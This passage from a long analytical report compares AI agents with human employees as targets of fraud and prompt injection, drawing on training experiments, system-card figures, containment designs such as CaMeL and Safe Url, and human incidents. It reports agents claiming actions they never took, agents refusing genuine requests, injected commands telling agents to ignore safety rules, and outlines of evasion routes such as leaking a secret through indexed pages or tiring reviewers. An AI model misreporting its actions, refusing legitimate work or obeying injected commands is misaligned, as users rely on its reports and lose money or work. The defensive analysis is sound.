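Experiments on a smaller set of tasks suggest why the full method worked better. When the researchers rewarded the agent only at the end of each conversation, it learned to refuse more attacks than it had before training, but it checked far fewer claims than the fully trained version (14.2% against 25.2%). When they used a weaker attacker in training, attacks on the trained agent succeeded 52.5% of the time instead of 40%. More training didn't always help, since the success rate was 40% after five rounds and 45% after seven, although a difference that small could be chance.

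Resisting fraud is of little use if the agent also refuses its user's real friends and coworkers, so He and colleagues also tested the agents on genuine requests.

| Agent | Fell for attacks | Fell for attacks with prompt injection added | Refused genuine requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 84.3% | 86.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, after META-SEA | 38.8% | 51.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 45% |
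| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 55% |

Training stopped more than half of the attacks that used to succeed, but the trained model refused one genuine request in twenty. It carried out 77.5% of the genuine requests after checking them first. Before training, it did this for at most 12.5% and carried out the rest unchecked. GPT-5.4 fell for far fewer frauds but refused nearly half of the genuine requests, so comparing the two by attack success rate alone would be misleading. In this test, though, every genuine request came from someone the agent could reach and who confirmed it. The task would have been harder if some requesters had been unreachable, such as a finance director in a meeting with her phone off.

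This is good evidence that training can reduce persuadability, because the model improved on human-written frauds it had not seen in training, without becoming useless. The fraudster in the test adapted during each conversation, but nobody rewrote the plans to exploit the trained model's weaknesses. Tan and colleagues did rewrite their emails in this way, and a criminal would do the same.

A provider that tested its agent only on weak attacks would badly underestimate the risk of manipulation. When He and colleagues asked language models to write new frauds from just a subject and a difficulty level, the best set fooled the untrained Qwen3-8B 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for human-written frauds. In the machine-written frauds, the scammer asked for implausible sums straight away or mentioned things that didn't exist.

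### The safety prompt and the call that never happened

A deployer usually can't retrain a provider's model, but it can add a safety prompt with standing instructions to be careful. With such a prompt, GPT-5.4's attack success rate on the Chinese tasks fell from 18.1% to 0.6%, or one task out of 160. This result resembles that of the 15-month staff trial, where one-line warnings worked much better than lessons.

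The safety prompt gave much less protection when the fraudster added blunt commands, such as telling the agent to ignore its safety rules and transfer the money at once. GPT-5.4 then failed 45% of the tasks with the prompt, compared with 68.8% without it.

Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 35% of the ordinary frauds but only 15.6% of those with injected commands, apparently because the commands, which an office worker would find absurd, alerted it to the fraud. GPT-6 did worse with injected commands, falling for 42.5% of those frauds compared with 16.9% of the ordinary ones. Resisting a convincing story and resisting an injected command therefore seem to be separate skills, and a provider has to train and test both.

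He and colleagues also counted "ungrounded action claims," in which an agent says it has done something but never used the tool that would do it. One agent wrote "I have already called the police" without calling anyone. Promises and plans don't count. On the Chinese tasks, GPT-6 made 54 of these claims and Claude Opus 4.6 made 195, more than one per conversation.

Safety prompts can increase the number of ungrounded claims a model makes. One prompt reduced the attack success rate of GLM-5, a Chinese model, from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the model's ungrounded claims rose from 187 to 221. The optimised safety instructions for Qwen3-8B almost doubled its ungrounded claims, from 120 to 238. For GPT-5.4, the number fell slightly. META-SEA training cut Qwen3-8B's ungrounded claims to 37.

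He and colleagues consider much of the apparent safety in such cases superficial. However, the count combines cases that affect the user differently. Falsely telling a fraudster that the money is on its way might protect the user for a while. Telling the user that the bank has frozen the account, when nobody has contacted the bank, could stop the user from calling the bank in time. An employee who did that would probably face discipline for the false report, even if the employer forgave the original mistake. When an agent does it, the user relies on a report that the product made up, which is a reason to hold the provider responsible for more than the deception itself.

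### What the system cards report

Providers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the kind of figures missing from the company's account of Atlas. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with the GPT-Red approach. In tests with automated attacks hidden in outside content, the model resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, so its failure rate was about one-eighteenth of the earlier figure.

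The attacks in that test came from the same family of attackers that OpenAI uses for training. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to attack AI systems, supplied 1,810 outside attacks. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, these succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about a threefold improvement. Some of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5% comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one. But 15 independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would succeed at least once only about 3% of the time, so the outside attacks were probably harder too.

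The Gray Swan attacks come from competitions held by April 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra was released, so nobody had tailored them to it. Testing with older attacks could make any newer model seem more resistant than it is. OpenAI says something similar about its jailbreak tests, on which older models score badly partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

Another test in the same card checks whether the training carries over to a different kind of manipulation. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and let them find a message board full of instructions to act improperly, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

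Models from one company can differ widely in how well they resist indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) puts Sol's failure rate at 2.87%, almost 14 times the 0.21% of GPT-6 Astra. A deployer that chooses the weaker model to save money shares responsibility when that model is manipulated, provided that both figures were available when it chose.

Anthropic has also reported progress. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises the company's June system card, adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time on Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5, a version of the same model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

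Both companies have since released newer models, but newer models aren't always more resistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found those November models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, so it adjusted what they refuse. This concerns jailbreaking, not prompt injection, but it shows that resistance acquired by one version may need rebuilding in the next. Employers face a similar problem with staff turnover, although a new model replaces every agent at once.

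### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

Once a provider has retrained a model, it can improve every copy at once, whereas an employer can't teach a thousand people something overnight and be sure that they all learned it. OpenAI, for example, sent the retrained Atlas agent to all users of the browser.

Copies of a model share whatever weaknesses remain, which changes the risk even if the average number of failures is the same. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of being fooled. On average, 100 will be fooled, and the number will usually be between 80 and 120. The chance that nobody is fooled is 0.9^1,000, which is practically zero.

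Now suppose that 1,000 copies of one agent receive the email, with a 10% chance that they all fall for it and a 90% chance that they all resist it. The average is again 100 failures, but the actual number is always either 0 or 1,000.

| | 1,000 employees | 1,000 copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of no failures | Practically zero | 90% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 10% |
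| Loss at £5,000 per failure | About £500,000 each time | Nothing, or £5 million |

Which is worse depends on the attack. If one stolen password is enough to get into the company's network, the copies are much safer, because nine times out of ten the attacker gets nothing. If the loss grows with each failure, the average loss is the same, but a company that could survive losing £500,000 might not survive losing £5 million.

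The copies also lose the protection that comes from disagreement. In the 15-month staff trial, employees who recognised a phishing email could warn those who had not. No copy raises the alarm if they all believe the same lie, though the warning is immediate if they all recognise it.

Neither column is quite realistic. Employees don't fail independently, since a plausible email raises the risk for all of them. Because copies of an agent work with different mailboxes and their output varies from run to run, they don't always fail together. The attack on Deep Research worked only about half the time against the same agent. But copies are surely closer to the second column than employees are. Mixing agents from several providers would help less than one might hope, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that emails written to fool one company's model usually worked on others.

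### A hundred attempts

Attackers can also try again. An attack with a 1% chance of succeeding has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The table shows the same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's own test.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success at 1% each | At 0.21% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
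| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 88% |

The same calculation applies to 100 employees who each receive one email, so it isn't unique to agents. But it does mean that a low success rate per attempt may be poor protection for an agent that reads thousands of messages from strangers.

Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If further attempts had been independent, eight attempts would have raised the success rate to about 79%, but it took 200 to reach 78.6%. Attacks probably succeeded early in some scenarios and kept failing in others, so later attempts added much less than they would have if independent. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted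 all 200 attempts even without the extra safeguards.

Persistence is therefore most dangerous when the attacker can vary the trick or move on to other targets. If someone sends one email to each of 100 companies, each company's security staff can see only one message and may have no reason to think it unusual. If those companies all use the same agent, its provider is the only defender that could see all 100 attempts.

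## Tests of safeguards that assume the deception succeeds

Even a well-trained agent will believe some lies, and the harm each one does depends on what the agent can do next. Containment means placing limits outside the deceived party so that a successful deception does little harm. Employers use it to protect themselves when their staff are fooled, and some of the results are far better than any from the training trials.

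### What stopped 1,800 emails

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks many employers rely too heavily on staff to spot phishing. The NCSC's *Phishing attacks* recommends four layers of defence:

1. Make it hard for attackers to reach staff, for example by filtering email.
2. Help staff recognise and report suspicious messages.
3. Protect the organisation from the phishing emails that staff fall for.
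4. Respond quickly to incidents.

The guidance includes the case of a financial company with about 4,000 employees. The company received 1,800 emails that were disguised as urgent invoices and carried Dridex, a family of malware.

| Defence | What it did | Emails still a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Stopped 1,750 | 50 |
| Staff | Ignored or reported 36 | 14 |
| Up-to-date devices | Kept the malware from running 13 times | 1 |
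| Monitoring and response | Blocked the malware's call to its operator, and staff cleaned the device within hours | 0 |

Staff clicked on 14 of the 50 emails that reached them, or 28%. Training that halved this rate would have prevented seven clicks. The device updates prevented 13 infections without anyone having to notice anything. Staff still mattered, because their 25 reports, some from people who had already clicked, were the first sign that the attack had got past the filter.

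The NCSC chose this case to illustrate its advice, so the case doesn't show how often the layers work this well. All 13 devices that resisted the malware did so because they were up to date, so an attack that used a flaw nobody had yet fixed might have infected all 14.

### A login that a fake site can't steal

Many companies ask staff for a one-time code as well as a password. This offers limited protection, because someone who types a password into a fake site will probably type the code there too.

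In July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received text messages within a minute that linked to a copy of the company's login page. The attacker had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier. Cloudflare (2022) reported that three employees entered their passwords. The page immediately sent each password to the attacker, then asked for a one-time code, which the attacker could have used on the real site before it expired.

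Cloudflare doesn't use these codes. It gives every employee a physical security key that works only with the web address where the employee registered it. Even an employee who fully believes the fake page is real can't use the key to log the attacker in. The attacker tried the stolen passwords on the real site but couldn't log in without the keys. Cloudflare didn't reprimand the three employees.

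A very similar attack breached the technology company Twilio at about the same time. Cloudflare credits its escape to the keys and to security products that it sells, so it has an interest in this explanation. But the message clearly fooled some of its staff, and the keys are the most obvious reason why their passwords were useless to the attackers.

Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that no work account among its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished since it made security keys compulsory in early 2017. Google (2019) also spent a year studying with two American universities how well different protections prevent account hijacking. The study examined more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts, according to Bitdefender. In Tripwire's summary, a code sent by text message stopped 96% of mass phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. A prompt on the owner's phone stopped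 99% of mass attacks and 90% of targeted ones, and security keys stopped all attacks of both kinds. Google's own staff had to use keys, so their result can't be explained by more careful people choosing to use them.

Keys protect only the login. They don't block the remote-control software that the fake Cloudflare page was also set up to install, or stop a clerk from paying a false invoice.

### The second channel and the second signature

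The NCSC advises organisations to guard against false invoices by verifying every important email request another way, such as by phone. The bank PNC recommends requiring two people to approve large payments and calling a known contact, since a fraudster can supply a phone number along with the invoice. The Atlanta Fed (2021), a regional arm of the US central bank, describes some companies that refuse to take payment requests by email and others that have suppliers update their own bank details on a secure website.

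Neither PNC nor the Atlanta Fed reports how much fraud these checks prevent, but they don't prevent all of it. AFP (2026), an association of finance professionals, found that email payment fraud affected about three-quarters of the organisations it surveyed, and it describes fraudsters exploiting "small breakdowns in verification".

A second signature helps only if the second person also checks. Suppose a false invoice fools one clerk in ten. Two clerks who check it separately will both approve it about one time in a hundred, but if the second signs whatever the first has signed, the rate stays at one in ten. Two-person approval also slows legitimate payments, and one bank customer that declined it for this reason later lost its money and its court case.

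Least privilege, the practice of giving people only the access their job needs, doesn't depend on anyone noticing the deception. The NCSC points out that the damage an attacker can do is proportionate to the privileges of the stolen account, so it advises people with administrator accounts not to use them for reading email or browsing. Least privilege is the easiest safeguard to apply to agents, because a deployer can withhold a tool from an agent without causing resentment or slowing its other work.

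### The clerk with a £50 limit

In OpenAI's example, a company expects customers to mislead its customer-service clerk now and then, so its software limits how much the clerk can refund. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the agent's job would work under and apply the same ones to the agent.

Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts to get a refund from an agent, and 1% succeed.

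| | £2,000 per successful fraud | £50 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Successful frauds | 100 | 100 |
| Total loss | £200,000 | £5,000 |
| Average gain per attempt | £20 | 50p |

To get the same result through training alone, the provider would have to reduce the success rate from 1% to 0.025%, or one attempt in 4,000. The cap also works against stories nobody has thought of yet, because the software only compares two amounts.

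A cap on each refund isn't enough if one person can claim 40 times, so the company also needs a limit per customer. It needs someone competent to handle claims above the cap, too. A cap doesn't help when a single mistake does all the damage, as when an agent sends a confidential merger plan to a stranger.

For leaks like this, OpenAI uses source-sink analysis. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. In the Deep Research attack, the source was the inbox and the sink was the ability to contact an outside server. An attacker needs both, so a developer who can't secure the source can still restrict the sink.

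OpenAI's Safe Url guards against data leaks through web addresses. Opening a web page sends its address to the site's owner, so an attacker who gets an agent to add a person's name to the end of an address can read that name in the site's records. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites doesn't solve this, because many trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere and a strict list produces so many false alarms that people learn to ignore them.

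Safe Url instead checks whether the exact address is already in an index of public web pages, which OpenAI builds without access to anyone's conversations. If it is, the address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, and the agent can open it. If not, the agent has to look for another page or the user sees a warning.

A web address containing an employee's name and home address would almost certainly be missing from the index, so the check should stop even an agent that fully believes the human-resources email. But an attacker could in principle get around the check by publishing one page for each letter of the alphabet, waiting for the index to include them, and having the agent spell out a secret by opening them in order. OpenAI says that the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, and it gives no figures on how often the check stops a leak or interrupts someone needlessly.

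### Designs that keep strangers away from the controls

Safe Url protects only one sink. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for the whole agent: once the agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

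| Design | How the agent works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of actions before it reads outside material | Alter the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | Has a separate model read each document and return something simple, such as yes or no | Get one document wrongly classified |
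| Dual LLM | Uses one language model to plan and act, and another without tools to read outside text | Corrupt the information that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | Writes a whole program first, then runs it on outside material | Corrupt the information that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Turns the user's message into a query, then deletes the message before it replies | Influence the query |

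For example, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. Under "plan, then execute", the agent commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing John, before it looks at any calendar entry. A hostile entry can change the email's text, but it can't add a second recipient.

All six designs give up some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents can do safely.

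### How CaMeL works

The most studied of these systems is CaMeL, introduced in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It combines the last two ideas for separating plans from outside text, a program written in advance and a second model that does the reading. Willison, who had proposed the two-model design, goes through an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

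1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a reading model that has no tools. This model has to return an email address.
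4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an untrusted email. Anything the program derives from that address inherits the label.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the label against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted addresses and this isn't one of them, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

Hidden text in the email can still trick the reading model into returning the attacker's address. In Willison's original design, the reminder would have gone to that address. In CaMeL, the address keeps its label until the point of sending, where the policy can catch it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that these labels, called capabilities, record both where information came from and who may read it. They serve much the same purpose as the tokens in Hardy's solution to the confused compiler. An ordinary agent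 can't use that solution because it handles instructions and data as one stream.

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from adding steps to the program, because the planning model finishes writing the program before the system fetches the text. It also keeps untrusted information from going anywhere the policy forbids, provided the labels are correct.

It doesn't make either model harder to fool. If the program's rule is "pay the refund if the department head approved it", a forged approval still leads to a payment unless the policy requires better evidence. Researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses between paths that the program already contains.

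The labels aren't always right either. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found several gaps in how CaMeL assigns them. In one, a program changes a variable only if the user's secret bank balance meets some condition. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change takes place, so an unchanged variable stays public and its value reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of gap.

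### The price of the guarantee

CaMeL stops attacks very well in tests, but it also blocks many legitimate tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. The paper's own, less strict system completed 59.

Garby and colleagues ran only the banking tasks, with two models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished and completed 37.5% of the tasks. With the policies off, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with the other, and a few attacks got through.

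No strict policy could allow some of the lost tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it, so the payment has to depend on untrusted text, which the policy forbids. Garby and colleagues' own agent avoids this problem by letting the planning model declare in advance that it will trust certain information. This agent completed 75% of the tasks, compared with 67% for CaMeL using the same model without policies. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers removed the exception, the attack failed, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The refund dilemma therefore remains, but only for a few identifiable payments instead of everything the agent does.

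CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models in systems where one agent hands out work to others. With no policies, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A planning model has to write its program without seeing the material, and better models seem to be better at predicting what the material will look like.

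Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee can fail when agents communicate with each other. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. The applicant database contains a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent reads the database safely, and the coordinating agent puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its planning model reads the hidden text and adds the email. The data leaks even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules. The researchers' fix sends instructions and outside information separately, which lowers the average score by a further 3.2 points.

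On Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and never with the repair. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so for a customer using that model, the test showed a definite drawback and no benefit. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to succeed more often than the fixed ones they used.

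Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. The planner has to anticipate every pop-up and error message, so the average program grew from about 52 lines on AgentDojo to 213. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the protected version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It was also open to branch steering, where, for instance, a program that dismisses cookie notices may click on an advertisement that looks like one. A policy helps little here, because a click can do anything from closing a notice to sending money, depending on what is on the screen.

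Nikolaou and colleagues reduce a different drawback by checking the program before it runs. For example, a security team might require approval before its agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks that step, the checker rejects it before the agent acts and gives the planning model feedback on what to fix. The check is conservative, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Handing the decision back to a tired person

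Safe Url and CaMeL both prompt the user for a decision when they can't make one automatically. This works only if the user thinks about the question, and people often don't, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue.

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented for approval, so they seem to look harder at some requests than others.

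Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on programming tasks. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

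Anthropic was arguing for making the automated check the default, and the testers weren't risking their own files, so real users may do better than 13.6%. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline over the session, because the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end. Even after improvements, the automated check missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed to get past it. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

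Asking the user more questions can therefore make an agent less safe, as the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) predicts. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous commands in a day. If a guard asks about every command, the user faces hundreds of requests and refuses only 5% of the dangerous ones, which stops one every two days. If the guard asks only about the 20 commands that look riskiest, it misses three of the dangerous ones, but the user is less tired and refuses 17% of the other seven, which stops more than one a day. The better result with fewer questions is a reason to use them sparingly, but most of the dangerous commands get through in both cases, which is a reason not to rely on questions alone.

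Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 of the reports, some of them among the same 80, the request had shown the user a command without explaining what it would do to the files, so few people could have made an informed decision.

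*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether users are better protected when they write their own rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action individually. Others first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

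The participants with rules saw fewer requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. Users in this group approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since the group with fewer requests did worse. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel protected, much as the training page did for some staff in the 15-month trial.

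An attacker can exploit these habits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks that tire the reviewer or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. It also describes the safeguards in Operator, an earlier web-browsing agent from OpenAI. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. It also refused some risky tasks outright, which is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't depend on the user paying attention.

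### Limits on what people pay for

Every limit makes an agent less useful to the customer, but some matter more than others. A refund agent with a £50 cap still handles small claims instantly, while an assistant that completes 37.5% of its tasks instead of 70% may not be worth buying. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which shuts an agent off from the rest of the computer, as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability. If a limit annoys people enough, they may switch it off.

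How much usefulness is worth giving up therefore depends on the job. An agent that pays suppliers may need only a few kinds of action, and the company can list its suppliers' bank details in advance. CaMeL's restrictions would remove little of that agent's usefulness and could prevent a large loss. Someone planning a holiday needs an agent that can follow up whatever it finds, but it can do most of its work without access to a bank account. The choice is hardest for agents that people buy because they can do anything on a computer, since the strongest protection known still removes a large part of their value.

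### When a missing safeguard is a defect

In the refund example, the same 100 lies deceived both the capped and uncapped agents. The difference of £195,000 came entirely from a limit that can be written in a few lines of ordinary code. A company that left out the limit couldn't defend itself by proving that no model can detect every lie.

The same reasoning applies to staff. KrebsOnSecurity put the price of a basic security key at $20, so keys for 4,000 employees would have cost $80,000. An employer that knew about the keys, decided against them and then disciplined someone for typing a password into a convincing fake page would be blaming the employee for its own decision. In 2022 Cloudflare thought the same attack would probably have breached most organisations. That counts in favour of an employer that didn't use keys at the time, but it becomes a weaker defence as keys become standard.

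For agents, responsibility for a missing safeguard depends on who could have installed it. Only OpenAI can add Safe Url to ChatGPT, so its absence would be the provider's fault. A refund cap is usually the deployer's responsibility, because the deployer knows what a normal refund looks like, although the provider has to supply an agent that can work within one. CaMeL is harder to judge. Leaving it out of a general assistant isn't clearly unreasonable while it still blocks so much legitimate work, but a bank would have a weaker excuse if it let an agent pay new recipients based on an email. If better models continue to reduce the amount of legitimate work CaMeL blocks, more products will look defective without a similar safeguard.

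A confirmation prompt doesn't by itself clear the maker of blame. Someone who gets one clear question about sending £3,000 to a new account, and approves it without looking, is partly to blame. But a maker that asks the same person 100 questions a day, knowing from its own tests that people stop reading them, can hardly claim to have provided a safeguard.

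## Incidents: who was blamed and what was changed

Unlike a failed laboratory test, a real loss is something people can be blamed for, so employers, contractors and vendors all have reasons to explain it in the way that suits them. Such cases can be compared by who believed the lie, what check should have caught it, whom people publicly blamed, and what changed afterwards.

### Hewlett-Packard and the telephone companies

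In 2006 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard disclosed that investigators working for it had obtained the private telephone records of its own directors and of journalists to find out who was leaking boardroom discussions. The investigators posed as the people whose records they wanted. The telephone companies required callers to know personal details, such as part of a Social Security number, but the investigators had found these out, and the companies released the records.

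Patricia Dunn, who chaired the board and had started the inquiry, resigned. California charged her and four others, though a judge later dismissed the case against her. Hewlett-Packard paid the state $14.5 million to settle a civil suit. Lawmakers then passed new laws against obtaining telephone records under false pretences. The clerks who had believed the callers barely featured in the scandal.

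The clerks in this case were treated leniently, which is rare. The people who deceived them had been identified and had a rich client, so there were more obvious people to blame. When the fraudster is an unknown person abroad, people usually start by blaming those who were fooled.

### FACC's false president

FACC is an Austrian company that makes aircraft parts for Airbus and Boeing. In January 2016 it announced that someone posing as its chief executive, Walter Stephan, had emailed an employee and asked for money to be sent abroad for an acquisition. The acquisition didn't exist. Reuters (2016) put the cost at €42 million. According to a court summary quoted in a later Reuters report, the company transferred €54 million. The lower figure may leave out money that FACC got back.

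FACC first blamed the people closest to the mistake, then their superiors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CEO Sacked After $56 Million Whaling Attack*, the employee who sent the money and her immediate boss had reportedly lost their jobs before the chief executive did. FACC fired its finance chief in February, and in May its supervisory board dismissed the chief executive, Walter Stephan, at a 14-hour meeting. In its announcement, *DI Walter Stephan (CEO) was revoked from the management board* (2016), FACC accused him of having "severely violated his duties", particularly in connection with the fraud, but didn't name the duties.

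There is a reasonable case for holding a chief executive responsible. He didn't write the email, but he ran a company in which an email could set off transfers of around €50 million, and a junior employee can't change that. But the case depends on which controls he had neglected, and the announcement doesn't identify any. FACC later sued him, arguing that he should have done more to stop the fraud, and an Austrian court dismissed the lawsuit.

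In its announcement, FACC named an interim chief executive but mentioned no new payment controls. It may have added some internally, but replacing the chief executive would not by itself have stopped a second fraud of the same kind, because the fraudster could have signed the next email with the successor's name.

### Passwords by telephone

Two American companies, one of them the casino operator MGM Resorts, suffered expensive breaches in the late summer of 2023 after strangers telephoned a help desk. *You Taught Your Employees to Spot Social Engineering. Nobody Told Your AI*, a brief account from the network security vendor Portnox, says a ten-minute call to the help desk was enough to start an attack that froze MGM's slot machines and cost more than $100 million. It describes the person who took the call as "trying to be helpful" and blames weak controls, such as giving accounts more access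 than they need.

The other company was Clorox, which makes cleaning products. Its case is better documented because in July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the contractor that had run its help desk for over a decade. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* details Clorox's allegations.

Clorox says it had a clear procedure. From January 2023, help-desk workers were supposed to send callers to an identity-checking tool called MyID. If the tool wasn't available, they had to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. After resetting a password, they had to email both the employee and the manager. On 11 August, according to the suit, a caller pretending to be an employee got the help desk to make six changes to that employee's login, including two resets of the extra security step meant to protect an account if its password is stolen.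 Nobody checked the caller's identity or sent the emails. The caller then did much the same with the account of an IT security worker, which gave access to more sensitive parts of the network.

Clorox spent $49 million on repairs, and its sales volume was 6% lower over the following six months. It wants $380 million from Cognizant, plus punitive damages. It has received $100 million from insurers.

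In its suit, Clorox puts most of the blame on the contractor, Cognizant, rather than on the individual worker. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes Clorox's lawyers as writing, "The cybercriminal just called". Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had performed reasonably, and that it had never managed the company's cybersecurity. A Cognizant spokesperson called Clorox's own defences "inept".

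These are Clorox's allegations and Cognizant's press statement. Clorox chose which telephone transcripts to print, and large parts of the suit are redacted. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The ruling doesn't establish that the remaining allegations are true.

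Even if all of them are, both companies may be partly right. Every check in the procedure relied on the help-desk worker, who had to use the identity tool and send the emails that would have alerted the real employee. If the worker believed the caller, neither step would have seemed necessary. The worker's trust would have done far less damage if the system had refused to reset a password until MyID confirmed the caller's identity. The public account doesn't show which company could have set the system up that way.

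It would also help to know whether one worker ignored the rules or the whole desk usually did. Cognizant's managers presumably knew the procedures, because they went over them every week with Clorox's service-desk manager. But the desk's practice may have differed from its written rules, as it did on Hofling's wards.

Of the staff cases, this one most resembles buying an AI agent. Clorox wrote the instructions and decided what the help desk could access, while another company supplied and trained the people who were fooled. Each company said the decisive failure was in the other's part of the arrangement.

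### The wallet that nobody at xAI ran

The same division of labour appears in the best-known theft from an AI agent. Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, answers people on the social network X. Bankr, a separate service, carries out cryptocurrency transactions for people who post requests to its bot, Bankrbot. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account.

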